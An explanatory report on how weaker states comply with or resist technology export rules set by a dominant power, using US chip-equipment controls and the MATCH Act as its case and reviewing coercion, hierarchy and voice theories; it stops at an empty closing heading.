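# How weaker states respond to technology rules set by a dominant power, and whether a say in the rules changes their compliance

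## The states, the rules and what counts as compliance

States that lead in a technology often write rules on who may buy, sell or build it, and they usually need other states to carry those rules out. In late 2026 the most active dispute of this kind is over chipmaking machines. Under the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, allied governments would have to match American limits on selling these machines to China, or Washington would apply its own limits to their firms. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs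 on Nvidia, chip sales*.

That exchange raises the questions of whether weaker states do what a dominant power's rules require, and whether giving them a say in the rules changes what they do. Šefčovič's remark shows that he assumes it does, but that is an empirical claim, and a convenient one for any government that dislikes a rule on other grounds.

### The terms

A hegemon is a state strong enough in some field to set rules that other states find hard to refuse. In technology, the hegemon is mostly the United States, and in some fields China. A subordinate state is legally sovereign but depends on a hegemon for security, markets or technology. The term is not a judgement of a state's worth, and the dependence is rarely total. The Netherlands, for example, relies on the United States for its defence but is home to the only company that can build the most advanced chip-making machines. A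 technology regime is a set of formal or informal rules on who may make, sell, buy or use a technology.

Coercion means getting a state to act by threatening it with a loss. People also use the word to condemn, as when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called US restrictions "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in November 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The first sense covers both polite warnings about market access and ultimatums, whether or not the threat is justified.

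Backlash is resistance caused by the pressure itself, beyond what the rule's cost would produce. It is hard to distinguish from resistance to the cost. ASML, the Dutch machine maker, has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue from China, according to Eastland, so the Dutch government has enough reason to oppose tighter limits even if it doesn't resent being pushed. Demonstrating backlash would require a state that accepts a rule when a partner proposes it but rejects the same rule, at the same cost, when the partner makes threats. A state can also respond more quietly through diversification, which means spending to reduce its dependence on the hegemon so that the next threat has less force.

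Voice is a recognised part in making or changing a rule, and states can have more or less of it. At the lowest level, the hegemon only informs the other state of its decision. At the next level it consults, asking for views that it is free to ignore. Consultation can come after a rule takes effect. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put a set of chip-equipment rules into effect on 2 December 2024 and took comments on them until 31 January. Joint drafting goes further than consultation, since officials from both sides write the text together, though the hegemon may keep the last word. A vote gives a state a formal share in the decision, but the state can still lose. The strongest form of voice is a veto, which lets a state stop the rule altogether, as each member could in CoCom, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet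 bloc.

These rungs describe formal rights, which can differ a good deal from actual influence. A veto inside a club gives a state little influence if the hegemon can impose the same rule from outside. A government without a vote may still get much of what it wants if it licenses a machine that nobody else can build.

Voice could raise compliance in two ways. It may change what the rule says, so that it burdens the weaker state less or suits it better (the content effect), or it may make an unchanged rule more acceptable because the state had a part in it (the process effect). Researchers use the term "democracy premium" for the extra cooperation a rule produces when those bound by it chose it than when the same rule is imposed on them. Nearly every real gain in voice changes both the content and the process, since a state that wins a vote will use it to alter the text. Better compliance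 afterwards could therefore come from the better text alone.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer. The government keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technical knowledge. A firm with a foreign order looks up its product's category, then checks where the product is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Many sales need no licence. If a sale needs one, the firm applies and officials decide under a stated policy. They judge applications for some customers case by case on their merits, but apply a "presumption of denial" to others, refusing unless the applicant can show a strong reason to approve.

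Much of the control therefore lies in how officials handle applications. They can approve nearly everything or delay an application until the customer gives up, so two countries with identical lists can run very different controls. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the US bureau processed applications more slowly on average after the start of 2025, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. This slowdown required no change in the law. Inside the European Union, each member state makes its own licensing decisions, as the Commission's then trade chief, Valdis Dombrovskis, explained in Euronews' *Dutch curb on microchip tech exports for China could become EU-wide* (2023). Officials in The Hague therefore grant or refuse ASML's licences, although Šefčovič can protest on behalf of the whole bloc.

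### Rules that cross borders

An ordinary export control covers goods leaving the country that wrote it. An extraterritorial control is a national rule applied to goods, firms or persons in other countries. The consultancy Timewell (2026) contrasts the two main tests the United States uses to decide when a foreign product falls under its rules. The first measures the share of the product that is controlled American content. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. An item with no American parts can therefore still be subject to US control.

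US export controls can apply to a chip-making machine that a non-American firm builds outside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a small control chip inside the machine can bring it under these controls if an essential tool in the factory that made the chip was developed with US technology. The bureau presumed that any integrated circuit has passed through at least one such tool, because US tools are so common in chip factories. A firm selling chip-making equipment to certain listed Chinese companies must now treat a single chip anywhere in the machine as a warning sign to resolve before shipping.

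The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* generally cover a foreign-made product only if it derives from American technology and also meets a condition on its destination or customer. Even then, only some sales need a licence, so the exporter must check each one. The bureau's two 2024 rules on chip-making equipment largely exempt exports from a list of partner countries, including Japan, whose governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have the legal power to control the equipment themselves. One of the two also exempts exports from any country with equivalent controls of its own. These exemptions favour allies, but Washington wrote them and can withdraw them.

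The rule dates from 1959 and for sixty years covered mainly military items and satellites. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied it to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. It has expanded since, and Timewell counted eleven variants in force in October 2026. The rule can cover products with only an indirect link to US technology. In 2023 the bureau penalised the disk-drive maker Seagate for selling Huawei hard drives that were harmless in themselves, on the ground that equipment used to make them was derived from US technology.

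### Why a few countries matter so much

No single country controls the supply chain for compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. American firms supply most of the software for designing advanced chips and many of the tools for making them. The big American toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost about €150 million each in 2023, according to Euronews. Its older deep ultraviolet machines print coarser patterns, but Chinese factories can still use them to make fairly advanced chips. ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German firms, as Digi24 noted in *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

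Japan supplies other equipment, and its best-known equipment maker is Tokyo Electron. It also supplies specialised chemicals, such as the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires. The most advanced processors are made mainly in Taiwan, by TSMC. In South Korea, Samsung also makes processors, and Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the fast memory that AI chips need.

A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Several of these stages are chokepoints, and they belong to different countries. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington press firms at stages it does not own, but Washington cannot quickly replace those firms if they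 stop cooperating or lose the revenue that pays for their research.

### What a state can do with the rule

Compliance means conduct that matches a rule, whether the motive is interest, fear or acceptance. A government has several options short of full compliance, and some are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

| Response | What happens | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement | Officials adopt the rule, refuse licences under it and punish violators | The law, some prosecutions, a fall in the restricted trade |
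| Law without enforcement | The government adopts the rule, then approves most applications or rarely inspects | The law; seldom the licensing decisions |
| Delay | The government agrees in principle and takes months or years over the details | Promises without dates, and often a rush of sales |
| Evasion by firms | Companies reroute goods through third countries or subsidiaries, with or without official knowledge | Odd trade flows, leaks, court cases |
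| Open refusal | The government declines in public | The statement |
| Retaliation | The government imposes a cost on the hegemon in return | The countermeasure |

A state can comply to different degrees at the same time. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 and widened its curbs in 2023, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Yet in June 2026 Dutch rules still let ASML service equipment in advanced Chinese plants where American toolmakers could not, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explained. Whether this counts as incomplete compliance or as resistance with some concessions depends on whether one measures it against the Dutch rules or the American ones.

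Extraterritorial controls add another complication because they apply directly to foreign firms. A government may refuse to adopt a rule while its largest exporter complies fully for fear of US penalties. The United States then gets the conduct it wanted from the firm but no help from the government, so it must enforce the rule itself.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

Adopting a law and enforcing it need separate measures, and lawmakers recognize the difference. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a committee text of the MATCH Act, would have US officials bring back American controls against an ally that kept its law on the books but weakened it through licensing practice. The same officials would judge whether the ally had done so, and a compliance record compiled by the dominant power partly reflects how satisfied that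 power is with the ally.

A state can comply fully with a rule that achieves little. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. They were buying deep ultraviolet machines, many of which Dutch rules still allowed.

A state that adopts a rule favoured by a dominant power might have done the same without pressure. When the Dutch government announced new controls on chip equipment in March 2023, Euronews presented them as the result of months of American lobbying. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave parliament other reasons. She said they were meant to keep Dutch goods from undesirable uses, avoid long-term dependence on foreign suppliers and preserve Dutch leadership in the field. Both accounts may be true, and working out how much the lobbying contributed would require knowing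 what the government would have done without it.

Threats create a different distortion, because a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose a hegemon threatens 100 states and 70 give way at once. It punishes the other 30, and 6 of those then give way. A study of only the punishments would find a success rate of 20 per cent, although the hegemon got its way with 76 of the 100 states. Threats can also look more effective than they are, if a hegemon threatens only the states it expects to give way.

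Some pressure leaves hardly any record. The partisan newsletter amuse on X, in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, recounts how the first Trump administration stopped the sale of an ASML machine to a Chinese customer. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale outright, so the secretary of state raised it with the Dutch prime minister, Dutch officials saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. The newsletter's details deserve some caution, but the mechanism is plausible because a lapsed licence produces no new law or public refusal. Resistance can be quiet too. Digi24, relaying Politico, reported that Šefčovič asked EU ministers to discuss the MATCH Act discreetly so as not to provoke Washington, so public objections may well understate private ones.

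### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method avoids all of these problems. Formal models, which treat states as players weighing losses and threats, can show the conditions under which obeying is the better choice or a threat should fail, but not how often those conditions hold. Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating the process effect, because a researcher can give two groups the same rule and let only one of them choose it. But the subjects are usually individuals playing for small sums, and a ministry with an alliance to protect may behave quite differently.

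Survey experiments test citizens' reactions by randomly varying whether a foreign power requests a policy or demands it. They measure opinion, which a government may or may not follow. Cross-national statistics cover what states did across many countries and years, but they are subject to the problems of unseen threats and unknown alternatives. For older cases, historians can read government files, including private warnings. This makes the embargo on the Soviet bloc and the spread of nuclear controls the best cases for studying how pressure and a say in the rules affected decisions inside governments. But such cases are few and differ from one another in many ways. The current disputes over chips and AI involve the technology and the states of most interest today, but the participants are still bargaining, partly through what they tell reporters.

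## Models of why a weaker state obeys or resists

In the simplest model, a state complies with a rule if the cost of complying is no more than the expected loss from refusing. This condition is *c* ≤ *p* × *L*, where *c* is the yearly cost of complying, *p* is the chance that the dominant power carries out its threat to punish refusal, and *L* is the state's yearly loss if it does.

### A worked example

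In a hypothetical case, a rule costs a state 3 a year in lost sales. The dominant power threatens a loss of 10 for refusing, and the state puts the chance of punishment at 0.4. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of 4, so the state complies.

Suppose the state can spend 1, once, on a second supplier for something it buys only from the hegemon, and that this cuts the threatened loss to 6. Refusing then costs 2.4 a year, less than the 3 it costs to comply, so the state refuses. It saves 0.6 a year and recovers its outlay within two years. If the hegemon instead narrows the rule so that compliance costs 2, the state complies with or without the second supplier and has no reason to pay for one.

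| Invented case | Cost of complying | Threatened loss | Expected cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 3 | 10 | 4 | Comply |
| Original rule, second supplier | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | Refuse |
| Narrower rule | 2 | 10 | 4 | Comply |
| Narrower rule, second supplier | 2 | 6 | 2.4 | Comply |

The benefit of the narrower rule depends on the state believing the rule will stay narrow. Suppose the state sees an even chance that the hegemon will soon widen the rule, so that compliance costs 3.8 from then on. A second supplier would save the state 1.4 a year if that happened, or 0.7 a year on average, which makes investing in one worthwhile again. A hegemon that keeps rewriting its rules can therefore drive states to diversify even when the current rule costs little to follow.

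The condition has no term for backlash, but one is easy to add. Giving in to a threat may have its own cost, for instance if voters turn against a government that takes orders from abroad. If that cost is 1.5 a year, the total cost of complying with the original rule rises to 4.5, and the state refuses even though neither the rule nor the punishment has changed. Retaliation by a rival power such as China would also raise the cost of complying.

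It would count against the condition if a state refused to obey despite a heavy and likely loss, or obeyed a burdensome rule that nobody enforces. In practice, the condition is hard to refute, because an analyst can explain any refusal afterwards by supposing that the state thought punishment unlikely. A fair test needs an estimate of the loss made before the state decides.

### Where a threat gets its force

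How much a weaker state loses by resisting depends on what the dominant power can withhold. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for one source of this power. Payments, data and parts move through networks with a few central hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic or cut others off from the hub. If a state were cut off this way and rerouted its business at little cost, that would count against their account.

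*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents a three-stage mathematical model of a hegemon's power over foreign firms. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. Then the hegemon makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer: meet its demands or lose the inputs it controls. The demands can include payments, limits on what the firm buys, and political concessions. Finally, firms produce and trade. The order matters because a government must build alternatives to the controlled inputs before the hegemon makes its offer.

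A firm accepts the offer only if accepting leaves it at least as well off as refusing. Clayton and colleagues call this the participation constraint, which in slightly simplified notation is *V* − *T* ≥ *V*°. Here *V* is what the firm earns with the hegemon's inputs, *T* is the value of what the hegemon takes, and *V*° is what the firm would earn without those inputs. The hegemon's power is the gap between *V* and *V*°. If a firm would earn 100 with access and 80 without it, the hegemon can demand up to 20. If a domestic supplier raises the firm's earnings without access to 95, the hegemon can demand only up to 5.

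The hegemon therefore gains both from making its own inputs attractive and from keeping the alternatives poor. Economies of scale help with both. Universal use makes a payment system cheap and convenient, and it also keeps rival systems small and inconvenient. The hegemon may also subsidise its exports to stop foreign competitors from growing. Clayton and colleagues use this to explain why China might hold down the price of its manufactured goods.

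In this model, no firm refuses, because the hegemon knows exactly how much each one can bear and demands just that much. Firms resist instead by spending on alternatives beforehand. The hegemon would also be certain to punish a refusal, because each firm is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off. That assumption fits a minor bank better than ASML, which Washington could not cripple without hurting American companies that rely on its machines.

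### Why power rises steeply near full control

When a hegemon withholds its share of an imported input, buyers must rely on other foreign suppliers, and the effective price of the imported bundle rises. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the price is multiplied by (1/(1 − *ω*)) raised to the power 1/(*σ* − 1), where *ω* is the hegemon's share of the imports and *σ* measures how easily buyers can swap one foreign supplier for another. They set *σ* at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. These values give the following results.

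| Share of imports the hegemon withholds | Price of imported goods multiplied by | Price of imported financial services multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |

For financial services, the step from 85 to 95 per cent quadruples the price. A target can reduce its loss by switching to domestic suppliers, but the pattern holds. An alternative supplier with a tenth of the market can remove much of the hegemon's power over a small or medium-sized economy. Such a state therefore needs to diversify only a little, provided it picks the right inputs.

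The same arithmetic gives the hegemon's partners bargaining power. A coalition that controls 95 per cent of an input loses much of its power if one member with 10 per cent stays out. The model largely leaves this possibility unexplored because its estimates are based on the assumption that only a hegemon can cut off exports, although the Netherlands and Japan can withhold chip-making equipment themselves.

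Using trade data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues estimated how much profit firms in each country would lose without American or Chinese supplies. Financial services were an important source of American power, while almost all Chinese power came from manufactured goods. Geography also mattered, as the United States had strong power over Mexico and China had strong power over Vietnam. Together, the United States and its allies, including the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, often supplied more than 80 or 90 per cent of a country's imported financial services.

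These estimates use very broad categories of goods, so they reveal little about power over chips. The economists acknowledge that the estimates may hide Chinese control of rare earths. The calculation also assumes that firms have time to rearrange their purchases, so the damage in the first months of a cut-off could be much worse.

### Diversification and self-restraint

In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every state cuts itself off from the hegemon completely. The hegemon would take the whole gap between *V* and *V*°, so a state would keep nothing of what it gained from the hegemon's system. Using that system would also take customers from the domestic alternative and leave the state weaker in the next round. Each government therefore bans the foreign service and subsidises its own, and the hegemon ends up with no power.

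Clayton and colleagues treat this as an extreme case. In their general model, the weaker state only tends to move away from the hegemon, and in some cases it doesn't move at all. If one firm's choices don't affect other firms' costs or productivity, the state's best defensive policy is to do nothing. The case for diversification is strongest where scale matters, because firms acting alone will not build up the alternative that all of them would need in a crisis.

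Diversification that helps one state can hurt the rest. Whenever a country leaves a payment network, the network loses value for the remaining members, which gives them more reason to leave. Each government considers its own gain in security and ignores the harm to others. In the simple model, all countries end up worse off than they would have been with no hegemon and no defensive measures. States could limit the damage by acting together, for example if several of them built one shared alternative.

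The hegemon can avoid this outcome by binding itself to limit what it takes. If it commits to taking 5 per cent of what a firm earns with access, the firm in the earlier example pays 5 and keeps 95, which is more than the 80 it would earn alone. Too high a percentage drives states away, and zero brings the hegemon nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that in the simple model a small positive share leaves both sides better off than unrestrained coercion does. They suggest that international organisations such as the World Trade Organization serve partly to make such promises believable.

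Under this argument for restraint, a rule that binds only the hegemon would be enough if other states trusted it, even if none of them had a vote. The exemptions for allies in American chip-equipment controls are weak commitments by this standard, because the United States can revoke them. A veto over changes might be a stronger commitment, though the model does not include one.

After its 2014 invasion of Crimea, Russia developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) argues that this preparation helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia's large energy revenues that year are another plausible reason. The paper also uses language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports. It finds that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by increasing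 domestic research, while Western firms mostly reported complying with demands to sell less to China. The Chinese response is more informative because firms have a motive to report compliance.

The theory would lose support if threatened states diversified no faster than others, or if they spread their spending evenly across inputs instead of concentrating it on those with one dominant supplier. The claim about self-restraint would fail if states moved away from a hegemon bound by credible rules as quickly as from one that is not.

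### Alignment without threats

States may also follow a hegemon because similar rules make trade cheaper. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemonic Globalization*, model countries that prefer different policies but trade more profitably when their policies match. A large economy attracts others to its rules without threats. Each country that aligns makes alignment more attractive for the next, so even a state that dislikes the hegemon's policies may join once others have. In this model, coercion benefits only a medium-sized hegemon, because a small one attracts too few followers to make up for the trade it gives up, and a very large one does not need threats.

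Broner and colleagues collected 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020 and found that hegemons sign disproportionately many. Pairs of countries that sign more treaties also trade more, and the treaties tend to come before the trade. This fits their theory, but one cannot tell from a treaty whether a state signed out of interest or fear. Evidence that states adopted a hegemon's rules only after threats, and dropped them when the threats ended, would support the view that they obeyed out of fear.

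The two models lead to different advice on technology rules. If alignment drives compliance, the hegemon should worry most about a rival market large enough to reward countries for following different rules, as China's is for chip-making equipment. More threats would then do little to hold a coalition together. Broner and colleagues find that if countries' preferences differ enough, a rising power eventually stops aligning with the incumbent, whatever the incumbent threatens.

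### Successful threats that leave no record

Scholars tend to doubt that coercion works. The best-known survey of economic sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, found a success rate of 34 per cent for 1900 to 1990 and 24 per cent for sanctions imposed after 1973. Robert Pape reworked the same data and put the rate at 5 per cent. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that such figures miss most of the successes.

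His reasoning starts with a game in which a state threatens sanctions and the target either concedes or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the first state must carry out the threat or back down. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them should concede at once. If each side knew how much sanctions would hurt the other, and they could divide the disputed issue as they liked, no state would impose sanctions and every threat a state made would succeed.

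Real governments do impose sanctions, and theorists explain this by relaxing those assumptions. One side may misjudge the other. In the worked example, the state might have found its second supplier in secret. The hegemon would still believe that the state would lose 4 by refusing, so it would make the threat expecting compliance, and the state would refuse. Sanctions can also follow when the issue allows no compromise, or when the target fears that a concession will weaken it in later disputes. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) bases a model on such expectations of future conflict. The model implies that allies should give way more easily than adversaries. A hegemon that habitually threatens its allies, however, could lose that advantage.

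Only 5 of the 116 cases in the Hufbauer survey ended at the threat stage, and the survey codes 4 of those as complete successes. Five cases prove little, so Drezner turned to American attempts to change other countries' trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where threats are easier to observe. Many of these disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and they brought significantly larger concessions than those in which it did. Drezner had stated in advance that the argument would be false if threats alone did no better than sanctions.

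It is less clear how far this carries over to chips. Critics of the comparison say that states yield more readily over fishing nets than over security. Drezner replies that a demand to change domestic law is always political, and that several statistical studies found no sign that military threats made sanctions more successful. Chip controls resemble both kinds of dispute, since the United States asks allies to change their licensing rules, but for military reasons. Even if the pattern holds, it shows only that threats often win concessions, not whether officials enforce those concessions or how much the target later spends to escape the next threat.

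### Management or enforcement

In the models so far, a violation is a choice. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes disputed this in *On Compliance* (1993), the founding statement of the "managerial" view. They argued that states usually mean to keep their agreements and fall short mostly because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry it out, or the change takes time. They recommended clearer rules, better reporting and practical help, with only a minor role for punishment.

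In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally complied with little enforcement, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States often sign treaties that require hardly more than they would have done anyway, so they comply without being threatened. Downs and colleagues argued that the need for enforcement depends on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

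Giving a weaker state a say in a rule may raise compliance only by weakening the rule. In the worked example, narrowing the rule reduced the cost of complying from 3 to 2 and secured compliance. The hegemon lost nothing if this removed a pointless burden, but if it removed the machines that mattered most, compliance improved because the control was weaker. Data on compliance alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a fair comparison of imposed and negotiated rules has to hold their depth constant.

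If states kept a deep and burdensome agreement for years although no one could punish them for breaking it, that would be evidence against the enforcement view. Evidence against the managerial view would be capable governments, with clear obligations and plenty of time, still breaking rules whenever they benefited from doing so. Each view may be right about different states. The Netherlands has decades of experience with export licences, so if it applies looser limits than Washington wants, lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason. A country with few customs inspectors may fail to stop chip smuggling even if its government wants to.

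### Obedience in exchange for order

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake offers a different reason to obey. He describes relations between strong and weak states as a bargain. The dominant state supplies order, such as protection from attack and stable conditions for trade. In return, subordinate states follow its rules and accept, within limits, its right to issue them. The dominant state may punish disobedience, but its authority comes from the bargain, and a weaker state may obey a rule it dislikes because it values the whole arrangement.

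Lake measured security hierarchy by the presence of American troops and a state's lack of alliances independent of the United States. States that scored higher on these measures spent less on their own defence and were more likely to join American-led wars. Both findings fit the bargain, though a state that feared losing American protection might behave the same way. The participation constraint could cover that case if protection is the input the hegemon threatens to withhold.

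A better test is how officials act when the hegemon cannot easily see what they do. Officials who obey only out of fear should apply the rules less strictly when they expect no one to notice, for instance when approving individual export licences, while those who accept the hegemon's authority should still apply them. Lake's account would also fail if a hegemon stopped providing protection and market access and its subordinates kept obeying as before without any new threat.

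Lanoszka (2013), in *Beyond consent and coercion*, argues that relationships between stronger and weaker states should be judged by domination, rather than by how much they rest on consent or coercion, as scholars often do. The idea comes from republican political theory, in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master can stop being kind at any moment. A state is dominated if a stronger state can interfere whenever and however it likes and the weaker one cannot leave the relationship peacefully by its own decision. States can be coerced without being dominated if they have authorised the coercion in advance for an agreed purpose and keep the right to withdraw.

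Lanoszka applies the distinction to the Cold War, comparing Soviet relations with Central and Eastern Europe to American relations with Western Europe. The well-known cases of Hungary and France illustrate the contrast. Soviet troops crushed Hungary's government within days of its 1956 announcement that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, whereas the United States withdrew its troops from France after France left NATO's military command in 1966.

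A state that can leave an alliance may still be unable to leave a technology regime within it. The foreign direct product rule applies to firms whose governments never agreed to it, Washington can widen it at will, and firms can escape it mainly by designing American technology out of their products. By Lanoszka's standard, this part of the relationship looks closer to domination than NATO does, even in years when Washington applies the rule lightly.

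The distinction matters for compliance only if states behave differently under the two arrangements, although no observation can refute the definition itself. If allies resisted a penalty they had authorised in advance as strongly as an equally costly one that the hegemon imposed without warning, domination would add nothing to cost as an explanation of their behaviour.

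## Theories of what a say in the rules changes

A say in a rule could improve a weaker state's compliance in four ways. These have different implications for cases where the dominant power consults a state and then leaves the rule unchanged.

The simplest way is through content, as with the narrowed rule in the worked example. If the text doesn't change, neither should compliance.

A say in the rules also lets a weaker state's ministry tell the dominant power things it often does not know, such as which local firms would lose sales and which traders could route goods around a ban. Compliance can then rise even if the text of the rules stays the same, because the dominant power can use the information to, for example, send inspectors to the likely smuggling routes. But the ministry has a motive to exaggerate the costs, and it may not report evasion that suits it.

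Giving weaker states a say can also make the dominant power's promise of restraint believable. In the worked example, if the weaker state could have vetoed any widening of the narrower rule, it would have had no reason to pay for a second supplier. Consultation alone doesn't have this effect, because the dominant power can consult weaker states and still widen the rule later.

Finally, having a say in a rule may lead officials to see it as more legitimate and so apply it more carefully. Compliance should rise even if the text, the penalties and the outlook are unchanged. This probably depends on officials believing that someone weighed their arguments. If they decide the consultation was for show, they may comply less than if nobody had consulted them.

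| What voice changes | Compliance if the hegemon consults but keeps the rule | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | No change | Compliance improves only where the text changed |
| Information | Rises only if the hegemon uses the information in enforcement or assistance | Less smuggling on routes the ally pointed out |
| Belief in restraint | No change, unless the state also gains a right to block later rules | Less spending on alternative suppliers |
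| Acceptance | Rises, or falls if the consultation looks like a sham | Stricter licensing where the hegemon cannot check |

Only acceptance is strictly a process effect. A state with a veto over future changes might also comply better with an unchanged rule purely out of self-interest, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell this from acceptance.

### Leaving or speaking up

The basic terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit and gives complaints time to work.

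A complaint has more influence if the person making it could leave. But if leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality leave first, and nobody is left to complain effectively. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and public money covered the railway's losses.

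In a technology regime, exit mostly means diversifying away from the dominant power's technology. Hirschman's account predicts that a state with no voice will spend more on escaping the rules, and that the dominant power will listen more to a state that could escape. The states best able to build alternatives are often the most useful partners, so a dominant power that ignores complaints may lose those partners first. Weak states sometimes ask for an exit clause when they join an organisation, in case the others outvote them. Hirschman's account would be less convincing here if states with a real say diversified as fast as states without one.

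Joseph Grieco applied the idea to international institutions. Realists like Grieco expect states to guard their independence, which was hard to reconcile with the Maastricht Treaty, in which members of the European Community planned to give up their national currencies. In *The Maastricht Treaty, Economic and Monetary Union and the neo-realist research programme* (1995), Grieco argued that weaker but influential states will seek rules that give them an effective voice, so that a stronger partner cannot dominate them.

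Under the existing monetary system, governments had agreed to keep their exchange rates within set bands, which in practice meant following interest rates that the German central bank chose with Germany in mind. France had no vote on those rates, but in a European central bank its governor would have one vote, the same as Germany's.

This theory explains what France wanted better than why Germany agreed. It also addresses which institutions states seek, not whether they obey them. By November 2003 France and Germany were both breaking the euro's deficit limits, which they had helped to write, and their voice in the institution helped them persuade other finance ministers to suspend the penalty procedure.

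### Whether a hegemon can bind itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) explains why the strongest state would give others a say. The winner of a major war can use its new power to dominate weaker states, go home and abandon them, or build an order that they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. Ikenberry's answer is strategic restraint, in which the leading state accepts institutions that "limit the returns to power", so that losing one dispute doesn't put everything at risk, and the weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the leader. The leading state gives up some gains now for arrangements that may last beyond the peak of its power.

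Ikenberry expects states to strike this bargain when the gap in power between them is wide and they are democracies. A wide gap makes weak states eager for protection and lets the hegemon wait for its rewards. Democracies are more credible partners, and their openness gives foreigners a kind of informal voice, because allied diplomats can see an American decision coming and lobby the people who will make it.

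Ikenberry's evidence comes from the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He finds the most restraint after 1945, when the United States led the creation of NATO, the United Nations and the Bretton Woods financial institutions. These arrangements survived the loss of the allies' common enemy in 1991, and the allies did not band together against American power. The 1919 settlement fits his theory less well. Ikenberry thinks an institutional bargain was possible and blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor American diplomacy. He may be right, but he has only three cases, so attributing one of them to bad luck considerably weakens the test of his theory.

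In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) doubted that institutions bind a hegemon. He argued that an institution the hegemon controls can bind weak states but not the hegemon, while an independent one is too weak to bind a powerful state. He thought the allies had stayed because they trusted American intentions, and that the institutions lasted because of that trust.

*Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters involving Jervis, Nau and Schweller, continued the argument. Robert Jervis conceded that an institution will not stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break its rules. He thought institutions have their effect earlier, by shaping what leaders want and which tools they have when they decide. Officials get used to cooperating, and interest groups form around the arrangement. For example, tariff cuts under the post-war General Agreement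 on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) increased trade, which in turn increased domestic support for more trade. Henry Nau pointed out that Ikenberry's account makes restraint depend on the power gap and on democracy, which leaves less for institutions to explain.

Schweller replied that Jervis's version is very hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say that states would have broken more rules without the institution. He suggested looking at how often members depart from the rules as the hegemon declines. If institutions change what states want, members should depart from the rules less often over time. If they do so more often, the rules depended on the hegemon's power all along.

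The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without Security Council authorisation and over French and German objections, which supports Schweller's view of the moment of decision. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, includes the war among the later developments that challenge the argument.

Whether a hegemon's promise about technology rules is believable depends largely on what it would lose by breaking it. It would lose little by ignoring an advisory committee. The promise is more believable if the hegemon's own courts would enforce it, or if the partner controls a chokepoint and could retaliate. But a partner with a chokepoint has that leverage with or without an institution, which is close to Schweller's point.

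### Obeying because the process was fair

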